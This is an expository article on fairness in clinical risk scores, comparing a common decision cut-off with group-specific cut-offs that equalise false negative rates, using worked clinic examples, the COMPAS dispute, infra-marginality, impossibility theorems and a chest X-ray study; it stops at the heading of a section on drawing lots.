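# Equal False Negative Rates and Group-Specific Cut-Offs in Clinical Risk Prediction

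## Risk scores, cut-offs and missed cases

Doctors use clinical risk scores to decide whom to offer a test or a treatment. A risk score uses facts about a patient, such as age, sex, blood pressure and laboratory results, to calculate the patient's risk, which is the probability that they have a condition or will develop it. Clinics that apply one cut-off to everybody usually miss a larger share of the sick in some groups than in others, whether the groups differ by race, sex, age or income. Some researchers and hospitals regard these gaps as unfair and close them by giving each group its own cut-off. Critics reply that this treats patients with the same risk differently.

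### From a risk to an offer

Some scores are diagnostic and estimate the probability that a person has a condition now. Others are prognostic and estimate the probability of an outcome over a set period (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026, *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*). SCORE2, which doctors in Europe use to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, is prognostic. Its developers sorted Europe into four regions by average risk and produced separate estimates for men and women (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025, *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*). A score may use a short regression formula or a large machine-learning model, but the difference hardly matters here because both produce a number between 0 and 100%.

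To turn that number into a decision, a clinic needs a cut-off, which much of the literature calls a "threshold". Patients whose risk is at or above the cut-off are "flagged" and get the offer. With a cut-off of 10%, a patient at 12% gets the offer and a patient at 9% does not.

In practice, a doctor can order the test for someone below the cut-off, and a flagged patient can decline it. Grote and Keeling (2022) emphasize this in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, and argue that a patient's complaint of unfairness concerns the final decision, not the algorithm's output. For simplicity, every flag is counted below as an offer of the test.

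### One thousand patients

Take a clinic that runs a score on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. It flags 250 people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Does not have the disease | 170 | 730 | 900 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

Five of the measures that matter for the dispute come straight out of these counts.

| Measure | Meaning | In this clinic |
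|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the group that has the disease | 100 of 1,000, or 10% |
| Sensitivity | Share of the sick who get the offer | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| False negative rate | Share of the sick who get no offer (one minus sensitivity) | 20 of 100, or 20% |
| False positive rate | Share of people without the disease who get the offer | 170 of 900, or 18.9% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged people who have the disease | 80 of 250, or 32% |

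Most confusion about these measures is about what to divide by. The 170 people who get a needless offer are 18.9% of those without the disease but 68% of those flagged, so the same errors can sound tolerable or terrible. Specialists make mistakes here too. Grote and Keeling define equal false negative rates by counting missed patients "relative to the Black population" and relative to the white one. Read literally, that would make the rate in this clinic 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. The rate is usually calculated only among people with the disease, which gives 20 out of 100, or 20%.

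The two errors do different kinds of harm. Chakradeo and colleagues note that in diabetes prediction, false positives use up tests and staff time and can lead clinicians to ignore warnings, while false negatives are missed cases, people who later develop diabetes without having had preventive care. A clinic can trade one error for the other by moving its cut-off. Suppose it lowers the cut-off until it flags 400 people, 90 of them sick. The false negative rate falls from 20% to 10%, but the false positive rate rises to 34.4% and the positive predictive value drops to 22.5%.

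The remaining term, calibration, describes the estimated risks themselves and does not depend on a cut-off. A score is calibrated if 20 in every 100 people given a risk of 20% have the condition, and the same holds at every other level of risk. As a fairness criterion, calibration should hold within each group. In the clinic above, it would mean that the 250 flagged patients had an average estimated risk of 32%, and the other 750 an average of about 2.7% (20 in 750). Calibration alone does not make a score useful. A score that gave all 1,000 patients a risk of 10% would be perfectly calibrated for the group as a whole, but the clinic could only flag everybody or nobody.

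### Why a gap looks unfair

Suppose a second group also has 1,000 patients, 100 of them sick, but the clinic misses 40 of the sick patients. A sick person in this group has a 60% chance of the offer, compared with 80% in the first group. Sick people in both groups stand to gain if a doctor finds the disease. In this example they differ only in their group, and that seems a poor reason for anyone's illness to be missed more often. If the second group is also poorer or already gets worse care, the gap adds to an existing disadvantage.

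Sometimes a fault in the score does cause a gap of this sort. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MELD, a score that helps decide who receives a liver transplant. MELD relies partly on creatinine, a substance whose level in the blood rises when the kidneys fail. Women typically have less creatinine than men, but the score applies the same reference standard to both sexes. It therefore tends to understate kidney problems in women and lowers their chance of a transplant.

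It is less clear whether every gap deserves the same suspicion. Grote and Keeling describe a patient's fairness complaint as one about less accurate diagnoses, or more missed cases, "due to bias arising at some point in the decision-making process". That wording doesn't address gaps that arise without bias. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (2025) starts from the idea that a model should perform similarly for different kinds of patients, but adds that not all differences in performance are equally important ethically. The best-known dispute over this point arose outside medicine.

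### From COMPAS to equal opportunity

The American company Northpointe sold COMPAS, a score that rates criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their likelihood of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and looked up which had faced new charges within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted any score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had such a score. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score.

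Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge of racial bias on the basis of predictive parity, meaning equal positive predictive values. By ProPublica's own count, 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants went on to reoffend, so a judge could interpret a high score in much the same way for both groups. Northpointe said the unequal error rates were "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently. ProPublica agreed that more high scores would be expected in a group with more rearrests, but stood by its finding, arguing that the situation looks very different to a defendant wrongly marked as a future criminal. The statistician Andrew Gelman similarly told its reporters that a score might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

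The two demands turned out to conflict as a matter of arithmetic. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, set out an identity that holds in any group. Write p for the base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The clinic's figures fit the identity, which gives a false positive rate of 0.1/0.9 × 0.68/0.32 × 0.8 = 0.189. In a group where 20% have the disease, keeping the positive predictive value at 32% and the false negative rate at 20% requires a false positive rate of 42.5%. So when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, two groups cannot match on all three measures. In Broward County, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so with roughly equal predictive values, some difference in error rates was unavoidable. The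 identity still allows equal false negative rates if the false positive rates can differ. It does not determine which measure should be allowed to differ, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

In October 2016, with the COMPAS dispute still fresh, three computer scientists had put the demand for equal error rates into exact form. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a criterion under the name equalised odds: given a person's true outcome, the decision must be statistically independent of the person's group. For a yes-or-no decision this means equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. They also offered a weaker version, equal opportunity, which drops the condition on false positives. In clinical terms it reads:

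Pr(offer | sick, group A) = Pr(offer | sick, group B)

This is a requirement of equal sensitivity, and so of equal false negative rates.

"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" uses lending as its main example. People who would repay a loan should have an equal chance of getting one, whatever their group. The paper contrasts this with demographic parity, which requires lenders to accept the same share of each group. A lender could satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. Where base rates of repayment differ, demographic parity also rules out even a perfect predictor, which equalised odds and equal opportunity always allow.

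### The criterion in medicine

Hardt and colleagues define equal opportunity for people with the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan. In medicine, the corresponding group is the sick, because they have the strongest claim to be offered care, although nobody would call diabetes an advantage. The more worrying type of error also changes. ProPublica's sharpest complaint about COMPAS concerned false positives, because a defendant could lose his liberty after being flagged. When a flag leads to a scan or a preventive drug, the greater concern is false negatives, the sick people who are never offered one.

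Researchers on fairness in medicine have widely adopted the criterion. Liu and colleagues examined 467 studies of fairness in clinical AI. Of these, 435 assessed fairness between groups, and 346 of those used performance measures, a family that includes equal opportunity and equalised odds. Only 14 considered calibration.

Equal opportunity is less prominent in a smaller review, *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026). Of its 35 studies on reducing bias, all published by November 2022, six used equal opportunity, three used equalised odds and eight used calibration. Equal opportunity is a common criterion among people who measure fairness, but those who build risk scores have often ignored fairness altogether. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rountree, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined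 45 highly cited papers on predicting cardiovascular disease and severe COVID-19 and found none that evaluated a fairness metric.

Specialists in clinical prediction have reservations about equal opportunity, the requirement that false negative rates be equal across groups. Matos and colleagues catalogued 63 fairness metrics and count equal opportunity among the few that have been rigorously studied. They advise against equalised odds because it combines two error rates into one result that is hard to interpret. They also warn that both metrics rely on false negative rates, which exist only at a particular cut-off, and that researchers often choose the cut-off without a clinical reason. For example, *The Potential of AI in Nursing Care* (2025), a multicentre study of patients' risk of falling, used equal opportunity as a fairness check and compared false negative rates at a cut-off based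 on the F1-score, which combines positive predictive value and sensitivity. The F1-score does not account for how much harm a fall does or how much effort it takes to prevent one.

Hardt and colleagues observed that a decision-maker can reach equal opportunity by using different cut-offs for different groups, without rebuilding the score. A clinic that does this replaces a common cut-off, which is the same point on the risk scale for everybody, with group-specific cut-offs. Liu and colleagues found 19 clinical studies that tuned cut-offs by subgroup.

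Suppose a clinic can equalize the false negative rates of two groups only by offering a test at a risk of 10% or higher in group A and 6% or higher in group B. A patient in group B with a risk of 7% is offered the test, but a patient in group A with a risk of 9% is not. If the score is calibrated in both groups, the patient in group A is more likely to be ill. The cut-offs give sick people in both groups the same chance of being offered the test, but people with the same risk can be treated differently depending on their group.

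## Why the best cut-off for each patient misses different shares of cases

The main argument for a common cut-off comes from decision theory. Every test or treatment has a break-even risk, at which a patient's expected benefit from being offered it equals the expected burden. Only patients above that risk do better with the offer. A clinic that uses the break-even risk as its cut-off for everyone therefore makes the best available decision for each patient, but it will almost always miss a larger share of the sick in one group than in another.

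### The break-even risk

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, derived the break-even risk by putting a value on each of four outcomes. Their own example is a judge who decides whom to detain before trial. For a clinic, the outcomes are these:

| | Patient has the disease | Patient does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | Benefit T: the doctor finds the disease | Cost N: a needless test |
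| No offer | Cost M: the disease goes unnoticed | Benefit H: no test, no worry |

A patient with risk r has a probability r of being in the first column. On average the offer is worth rT − (1 − r)N to this patient, and no offer is worth (1 − r)H − rM. The offer is at least as good when

r(T + M) ≥ (1 − r)(N + H)

Here T + M is the whole difference that an offer makes to a sick patient. Call it the gain, G. N + H is the whole difference that it makes to a healthy one. Call it the burden, B. Solving for r gives

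break-even risk = B / (B + G)

The break-even risk depends only on the ratio of burden to gain. If a sick patient gains nine times as much as a healthy one loses, the break-even risk is 10%.

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, a much longer paper with the same title, apply this to a blood test for diabetes. The test is a burden to everyone who has it, in money, time and discomfort. Patients who turn out to have diabetes also benefit from early treatment. The break-even risk is then the burden of the test divided by the benefit of treatment. If the benefit is 50 times the burden, the clinic should test everybody whose risk is at least 2%.

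The expected gain from an offer to a patient with risk r is rG − (1 − r)B. If the burden B is 1 unit and the gain G is 9 units, this becomes 10r − 1. A patient at 20% gains 1 unit on average, a patient at 40% gains 3, and a patient at 5% loses half a unit. The formula doesn't include the patient's group. Group membership may have helped to estimate the risk, as sex does in many heart scores, but once the risk is known, the group doesn't affect whether the offer is worthwhile.

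Suppose the clinic now raises the cut-off for one group to 25%. Members at 20% risk lose an offer worth 1 unit to each of them. If the clinic instead lowers the group's cut-off to 4%, members at 5% risk get an offer that does each of them half a unit of net harm. Either way, the people whose decisions change are worse off in expectation.

A common cut-off is best for each patient only in expectation. Among 100 patients at 5% risk, about five are sick and would each gain 9 units from a test, while the other 95 would each lose 1 unit. Testing all 100 would lose 95 units to gain 45, so withholding the test is right for each patient given what anyone knows at the time, but it turns out badly for the five who are sick. The case for a common cut-off rests on what the clinic could know beforehand, whereas false negative rates are calculated afterwards, only among patients who were sick, for whom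 withholding the test was or would have been the worse choice.

### Net benefit

The same values can be added up over all patients. A clinic that finds some number of cases, and makes some number of needless offers along the way, produces a total of G × cases − B × needless offers. Dividing by G expresses the total in cases found:

net benefit = cases found − needless offers × (break-even risk / (1 − break-even risk))

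The fraction at the end is the break-even risk written as odds. At a break-even risk of 10%, it is 1/9, so nine needless offers cancel out one case found. Statisticians usually divide the result by the number of patients so that clinics of different sizes can be compared.

The clinic from the introduction, which had 1,000 patients, flagged 250 people and found 80 cases, with 170 needless offers. With a lower cut-off, it flagged 400 people and found 90 cases, with 310 needless offers. At a break-even risk of 10%, the net benefit is 80 − 170/9 = 61.1 with the higher cut-off and 90 − 310/9 = 55.6 with the lower one, so lowering the cut-off does more harm than good. At a break-even risk of 5%, the figures are 71.1 and 73.7, so the lower cut-off is better. The result changes because 10 of the 150 additional people flagged were sick, an average risk of 6.7%, which is between the two break-even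 risks.

Net benefit is a sum over patients, so a rule that makes the best decision for each patient also gives the largest possible total. Corbett-Davies and colleagues stress that the interests of the individual and of the population don't conflict here. The rule is also best for each group taken separately, so a clinic that cared only about group A would choose the same cut-off for group A as a clinic that cared about everyone.

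### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on several assumptions, and Corbett-Davies and Goel set out most of them themselves.

- **Accurate risks.** The score has to capture each patient's actual risk. If it reports 10% for people in one group whose risk is really 15%, a common cut-off on the score is a stricter cut-off for them.
- **Equal stakes.** Gain and burden must stand in the same ratio for everyone. A patient for whom the test is more dangerous, or the treatment less effective, has a higher break-even risk.
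- **No shortage.** The clinic must be able to make the offer to everyone above the cut-off. If it has too few scanners, it has to turn away people who would benefit.
- **No effects on others.** The offer must matter only to the patient who receives it. Infectious disease is an obvious exception, because finding one case protects other people.

Corbett-Davies and Goel add that the decision-maker must be risk-neutral. Someone who prefers a modest but certain result to a less certain one that is better on average might reasonably depart from the rule.

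Corbett-Davies and colleagues think many medical decisions come close to meeting these conditions. A health service can in principle give everybody a diabetes blood test, and testing one person doesn't reduce anyone else's access to the test. In some clinics the conditions fail, and there can then be good reasons for different cut-offs that are unrelated to error rates. The rest of this section covers the case where all the conditions hold.

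### Two groups at one cut-off

When risks are calibrated, anyone who knows how they are spread through a group can work out its false negative rate. Among people with a risk of r, a share r is sick. For a group a and a cut-off t, this gives

false negative rate = E[r; r < t | a] / E[r | a]

E is the average over the group. The denominator is the group's average risk, which is its base rate. The numerator is the same average with risk set to zero for everyone at or above the cut-off, so it counts only the sick people who get no offer. Both depend on how many people are at each level of risk, and the denominator includes people far above the cut-off.

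In an example with two groups of 1,000 people, the break-even risk is 10%, and the clinic uses it as the cut-off for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Below the cut-off | 500 people at 5%, 25 of them sick | 500 people at 5%, 25 of them sick |
| Above the cut-off | 500 people at 20%, 100 of them sick | 500 people at 40%, 200 of them sick |
| Base rate | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| False negative rate | 25 of 125, or 20% | 25 of 225, or 11.1% |
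| False positive rate | 400 of 875, or 45.7% | 300 of 775, or 38.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 40% |

The clinic makes the offer to everyone at 20% or 40% risk and to no one at 5%, regardless of group. But a sick person in group A is almost twice as likely to go without the offer as a sick person in group B.

In each group, the clinic passes over 500 people, 25 of whom are sick, and these 500 look the same in both groups. The groups differ only in their other half, where every sick person gets the offer. That half includes 100 sick people in group A and 200 in group B, so the 25 missed cases make up 20% of all cases in group A (25 of 125) but about 11% in group B (25 of 225).

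The example also differs from COMPAS, where the group with the higher base rate had a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate. Here, Group B has the higher base rate, but both of its error rates are lower. The base rate alone doesn't determine which group will have the higher error rate.

A clinic could bring the two false negative rates together with group-specific cut-offs, but only by treating some people at the same risk differently.

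### Averages and margins

Economists call this problem infra-marginality. The "margin" is the cut-off, and the patients whose risk is close to it show how strict the clinic is. But error rates also count patients so far above or below the cut-off that no plausible change in strictness would affect them. When two groups have different proportions of such patients, their error rates can differ even though the clinic is equally strict with both.

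The problem first caused trouble in research on mortgage lending. A bank prejudiced against minority applicants would hold them to a stricter standard, so one might expect the minority borrowers it accepted to default less often. Some economists looked for lower default rates among minority borrowers, found none, and concluded that banks weren't discriminating. In January 1995 the *American Banker* and the *Wall Street Journal* ran articles presenting a study of government-insured mortgages as a challenge to claims of bias.

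Quigley and Galster both replied in the journal *Cityscape* in 1996. Quigley argued that the inference rested on confusing marginal borrowers with average ones, and that we learn "nothing at all about discrimination" from gaps in default rates. Galster explained that if a bank is prejudiced, minority borrowers who only just qualify will be better credit risks than white borrowers who only just qualify. But the average minority borrower may be a better or a worse risk than the average white one, depending on how creditworthiness is spread through each population.

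Researchers studying police searches had the same problem. The economist Gary Becker had proposed judging decisions by how often they succeed, which is called the outcome test. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) explains that if searches of minority drivers turn up weapons less often than searches of white drivers, then under the outcome test, this is a sign that officers search minorities on weaker evidence. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) gives a counterexample in which officers search every driver who is at least 10% likely to be carrying contraband, whatever the driver's race. Searches of white drivers succeed 75% of the time and searches of Black drivers 50% of the time, because the white drivers above the cut-off are further above it. The outcome test would wrongly indicate bias against Black drivers in this case, and it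 can also miss real bias in others.

According to *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016), Ian Ayres was the first to discuss the problem in detail, in 2002, though the lending researchers already knew about it. Knowles and colleagues made an early attempt to avoid it by proposing a model in which the share of successful searches ends up equal to the officers' cut-off, so the average can be used in place of the marginal rate. Even if that model holds for smugglers, it offers little help in medicine, where patients don't adjust their risk of cancer to the clinic's cut-off.

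A later solution, the threshold test, jointly estimates the officers' cut-off for each race and the spread of risk among drivers. *The Problem of Infra-Marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the outcome test can mislead in practice as well as in theory. *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, a study of police stops in California, extends the criticism of success rates to a proposal to measure discrimination by comparing error rates.

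The two-group clinic uses a 10% cut-off in both groups, but these statistics can mislead people into thinking that it treats the groups differently. Its offers are justified 20% of the time in group A and 40% of the time in group B, so someone applying Becker's test would conclude that the clinic is too quick to offer the test in group A. Someone comparing the false negative rates, 20% in group A and 11.1% in group B, would conclude that it is too slow to offer the test in group A.

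Researchers have to infer a police officer's cut-off from the results of searches because they can't see it directly. A clinic that uses a risk score has a written cut-off, so anyone can look up whether it is the same for both groups and then check whether a given score means the same risk in each.

### Equality as a coincidence

For two measures, unequal rates under a common cut-off extend well beyond groups A and B. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved (Theorem 9) that, for any break-even risk strictly between 0 and 100% and almost every set of group risk distributions, no policy that maximizes total benefit satisfies demographic parity (equal shares of each group getting the offer) or gives the groups equal false positive rates.

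"Almost every" here means that exceptions have probability zero, like picking two numbers between 0 and 1 at random and getting the same number twice. Equal error rates at the best common cut-off are an exception of this kind. The theorem assumes that risks are spread smoothly, without blocks of 500 people at exactly the same risk, so groups A and B illustrate the theorem but do not strictly meet its assumption.

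The proof slightly adjusts the distributions of two groups. It keeps the number of healthy people above the cut-off fixed in each group, but adds some healthy people below the cut-off to one and removes the same number from the other. The first group's false positive rate falls, because it now has more healthy people but the same number of them above the cut-off. The other group's rate rises. As the adjustment grows, the two rates can cross only once, so they are unequal for every size of adjustment except one.

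False negative rates are not part of the theorem's wording, but the same reasoning covers them. Write s for the number of sick people who get the offer and S for the number of sick people in the group, and let β be the number of sick people added below the cut-off in group A and removed from group B. The two false negative rates are equal only when

s_A / (S_A + β) = s_B / (S_B − β)

The left side falls as β grows and the right side rises, so once again there is at most one solution.

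Suppose group B had 1,000 people at 5% risk instead of 500. The clinic would then miss 50 of group B's 250 sick members, or 20%, the same share as in group A. If group B had a few more people at 5% risk, the rates would differ again. Whether the clinic passed the fairness check would depend on how many people were at 5% risk, even though it made the same decision about every one of them.

Corbett-Davies and Goel use a similar example to show why error rates are a poor guide to how well off a group is. They imagine that prosecutors begin to enforce minor drug laws mainly against Black people. The newly arrested defendants pose little risk of violence, so judges release them before trial. The false positive rate for Black defendants falls because the denominator now includes more low-risk defendants, even though the policy has harmed the group. In medicine, the denominator can change for harmless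 reasons. A screening programme that starts to record the risks of more low-risk people in one group may raise that group's false negative rate without withdrawing an offer from anyone.

The theorem shows only that exact equality almost never happens, and a hospital might accept false negative rates of 20% in one group and 19.8% in another. Corbett-Davies and colleagues say that the spirit of their criticism also applies when a rule only requires the rates to be close. That is true when groups have clearly different risk distributions, as A and B do. How often and how much the distributions differ depends on the disease and population, and has to be measured.

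### The impossibility results

The conflict between a common cut-off and equal error rates is easy to confuse with two better-known results. One is Chouldechova's identity from the introduction, which ties a group's two error rates to its base rate and its positive predictive value. The identity rules out equal error rates only when groups with different base rates must also have equal positive predictive values. In the two-group clinic, the positive predictive values are 20% and 40%, so the identity alone would not prevent equal error rates. The error rates differ because the clinic uses the best cut-off for everyone.

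Chouldechova explains why a calibrated score can have such different predictive values in two groups. Calibration concerns people with the same score, whereas the positive predictive value averages over everyone above the cut-off. If one group's flagged members are mostly just above the cut-off and the other's are far above it, infra-marginality again makes their averages differ, even though a given score indicates the same risk in both groups.

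Moving a common cut-off does not remove the gaps in error rates between groups either. Some critics of ProPublica said that its cut-off for "high risk", a COMPAS score above 4, was too low and that 7 was more suitable. Chouldechova found that large gaps remained at 7.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the other result. It does not involve a cut-off at all. They considered three demands on a score:

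1. The score is calibrated within each group.
2. Sick people have the same average score in each group.
3. Healthy people have the same average score in each group.

They proved that a score can meet all three demands only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have the same base rate.

A short calculation shows why. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its sick members and y the average score of its healthy members. Under calibration, the group's average score equals its base rate, so

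px + (1 − p)y = p

which rearranges to p(1 − x + y) = y. If two groups have the same x and the same y but different values of p, the equation can hold for both only when y = 0 and x = 1. That means every healthy person has a score of 0 and every sick person a score of 100%, which is perfect prediction.

In the two-group clinic, the average risk score of sick patients is 17% in group A and 36.1% in group B. Among healthy patients, it is 11.9% and 18.5%. Some such difference was unavoidable because the base rates differ (12.5% and 22.5%) and the score is far from perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three demands only if it is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal.

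They describe demands 2 and 3 as generalizations of equal false negative and false positive rates. The theorem is about average scores, though people often cite it as if it were about those rates. The difference matters most when base rates are equal. All three demands can then be met, for example by giving everybody the same score, but an informative score can still produce unequal false negative rates at the common cut-off.

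Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend one demand over another. Many readers have taken their result as proof that any choice sacrifices something valuable. Corbett-Davies and Goel are less troubled, because they think the impossibility results mostly reveal conflicts between definitions of fairness that were already problematic. This is a fair reply to someone who wants every statistic to match. But it leaves open whether a person who cares specifically about equal false negative rates is making a mistake, which mathematics can't settle.

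### Better information moves the rate

Better information can raise or lower a group's false negative rate, unless it makes the score perfect, which would bring every error rate to zero. People naturally respond to a high false negative rate by asking for a better score, and Hardt and colleagues argued that requiring equal error rates gives developers a reason to collect better data on the group with more errors.

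Suppose doctors find a blood marker that is informative only for the members of group A at 20% risk. It separates them into 200 people whose risk is really 5% and 300 whose risk is 30%. Or suppose the marker is informative only for the 500 people at 5% risk, and separates them into 400 at 2.5% and 100 at 15%. In both cases the cut-off stays at 10%, and the group still has 125 sick members. The table also includes a clinic that ignores its score and assigns everyone in the group the average risk of 12.5%.

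| What the clinic knows about group A | Offers | Sick people found | False negative rate | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 500 | 100 | 20% | 55.6 |
| Marker separates the people at 20% | 300 | 90 | 28% | 66.7 |
| Marker separates the people at 5% | 600 | 115 | 8% | 61.1 |
| Average risk only | 1,000 | 125 | 0% | 27.8 |

Either marker improves net benefit, but the one that improves it more raises the group's false negative rate to 28%, because some sick people now look low-risk. The other lowers the rate to 8%, below group B's 11.1%. The clinic that has no information about its patients misses no cases, but it does 875 unnecessary tests.

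Corbett-Davies and Goel found the same effect for false positives in the Broward County data. They measured prediction quality with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen person with the outcome above a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC for violent reoffending was 0.76 among Black defendants and 0.75 among white defendants, so the higher false positive rate among Black defendants did not come from poorer predictions.

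They then deliberately made the predictions for Black defendants worse by merging low-risk and high-risk people and giving them all the average score. As the predictions got worse, the false positive rate for Black defendants fell, and it matched the rate for white defendants when the AUC had dropped to 0.57, barely better than chance. At that point the Black defendants whom a judge would detain were no longer the riskiest ones but were, in the paper's words, "simply unlucky".

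A decision-maker can also discriminate by ignoring relevant information. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that ignores applicants' income and credit history and estimates risk from their neighbourhood alone. If people of different races default equally often within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still use them to refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in areas with many defaults. Similarly, if a clinic used only the average risk of 12.5% for everyone in group A, it would offer the test to nobody, because the break-even risk is 15%. The 500 people whose risk is 20% would miss a test they should be offered. The requirement of accurate risks is therefore stronger than calibration, because the clinic should also use the relevant information it has.

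### Chest X-rays at a shared cut-off

The argument so far has relied on invented clinics and data from outside medicine. Recent evidence from medical imaging also supports it, with some complications. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 models, each of which looks for one of 13 findings on chest X-rays, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung. They built the models on nine publicly available image-processing networks. They set each model's cut-off score so that the model detected 80% of the positive images in a validation set, then used that cut-off for all patients.

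They wanted to know whether gaps between groups arise because a model is worse at telling sick from healthy in one group, or only because of where the shared cut-off falls. AUC answers the first part, since it measures how well a model ranks patients within a group without reference to any cut-off. Two American hospitals had recorded patients' race. Within each of them, the results for the 117 models were:

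| Models with a statistically significant gap between race groups | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 107 | 54 |
| Sensitivity | 0 | 0 |

At one hospital, the median model produced 12 more false positives per 100 healthy images in the group with the highest rate than in the group with the lowest. At the other hospital, the gap was 6.

The evidence is weaker for false negatives, since no model had a significant race gap in sensitivity within either hospital. The researchers warn that this does not prove the gap is zero. Groups with fewer false positives also tended to have lower sensitivity. In the first hospital, the race group with the fewest false positives also had the lowest sensitivity in 60 of 117 models, compared with about 29 expected by chance. Among patients under 40 there, the median model wrongly flagged 13% of Hispanic or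 Latino patients' images without the finding and 28% of white patients'. It detected 50% of the findings in Hispanic or Latino patients and 70% in white patients. This pattern would be expected if one group's scores were lower overall.

Lotfinia and colleagues trained 22 more networks, some on racially balanced images and some on reports with all mention of race, sex and age removed, but the gaps in false positive rates remained. The gaps remained even in a network with random settings. They also looked at nine published studies from several kinds of medical imaging, where 36 of 49 gaps between patient groups in sensitivity or false positive rate were significant, compared with at most one of 34 gaps in AUC.

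Some group differences did not follow this pattern. The AUC itself differed significantly between age groups within hospitals in 64 of the 117 models, so these models were worse at ranking patients of some ages. Pooling patients from all the hospitals also produced a significant race gap in AUC in 40 models, but these gaps disappeared when the researchers looked at each hospital separately.

Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that a hospital that finds a race or sex gap should examine each group's cut-off before retraining the model. They did not test any method for changing cut-offs. Whether a change would be an improvement depends on how each group's cut-off compares with the break-even risk, and the study did not measure this. Its models gave extra weight to the rarer class, so their scores are not risks, and it set the cut-off to reach 80% sensitivity, not to match a break-even risk.

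Groups can have similar AUCs but different error rates for two reasons. The groups may differ in how risk is spread among their members, in which case the gap is infra-marginal and a common cut-off may already be best for everyone. Or the score may underestimate risk in one group, so that patients with the same score have different risks. A common cut-off is then in effect stricter for that group, and correcting the score would help its members. A hospital can't tell these cases apart using AUC, which depends only on the order of patients within a group, so it would have to check calibration in each group.

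## How group-specific cut-offs equalise false negative rates

Computer scientists call the use of group-specific cut-offs post-processing, because it starts from a finished risk score.

### The procedure

The hospital needs records of past patients that show each person's estimated risk, group and outcome. It then takes four steps.

1. For each group, take only the people who turned out to be sick, and work out what share of them falls below each possible cut-off. This gives a curve of the group's false negative rate, which climbs from 0 to 100% as the cut-off rises.
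2. Choose a target rate for all groups, such as 20%.
3. On each group's curve, find the cut-off at which the rate reaches the target.
4. Apply the cut-offs to fresh records and compare the groups' rates again.

With a target false negative rate of 20%, a group's cut-off is the predicted risk below which a fifth of its sick members fall. Steps 1 and 3 use only sick patients, so needless tests can affect the result only through the choice of target. Step 4 matters because the hospital chose the cut-offs to make the false negative rates match in the old records, so they would match there even if the original gap was due to chance in which patients the records included.

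*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example. At a common cut-off of 0.50, the false negative rates are 28.2% in one group and 52.6% in the other. Lowering the second group's cut-off to 0.30 reduces its false negative rate to 26.6% but raises its false positive rate from 9.3% to 26.9%. By Chouldechova's identity, its positive predictive value must then fall from 68.5% to about 54%.

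### Two ways to reach parity

In the two-group clinic from the previous section, half of each group has a 5% risk. The other half has a 20% risk in group A and a 40% risk in group B. With a 10% cut-off for both groups, the clinic misses 25 sick people in each group, which is 20% of the cases in group A and 11.1% in group B.

To equalise the false negative rates, the clinic could raise group B's rate to 20% by leaving 50 people at 40% risk untested. It would then miss 45 sick people in that group, 20 more than now. Or it could lower group A's rate to 11.1% by testing 222 more people at 5% risk, which would find about 11 of the 25 sick people it now misses.

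| | Common cut-off | Parity at 20% | Parity at 11.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers in group A | 500 | 500 | 722 |
| Offers in group B | 500 | 450 | 500 |
| Sick people found | 300 | 280 | 311 |
| Net benefit | 222.2 | 205.6 | 209.9 |

If a needless test counts as a loss of 1 unit, as before, each of the 50 untested people in group B loses 3 units on average, or 150 in total. Each of the 222 extra people tested in group A loses half a unit, or 111 in total. Parity at 11.1% therefore causes the smaller loss, and no other target causes less. It also finds more sick people than the common cut-off does, but it leads to 211 more needless tests.

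### When the clinic has to draw lots

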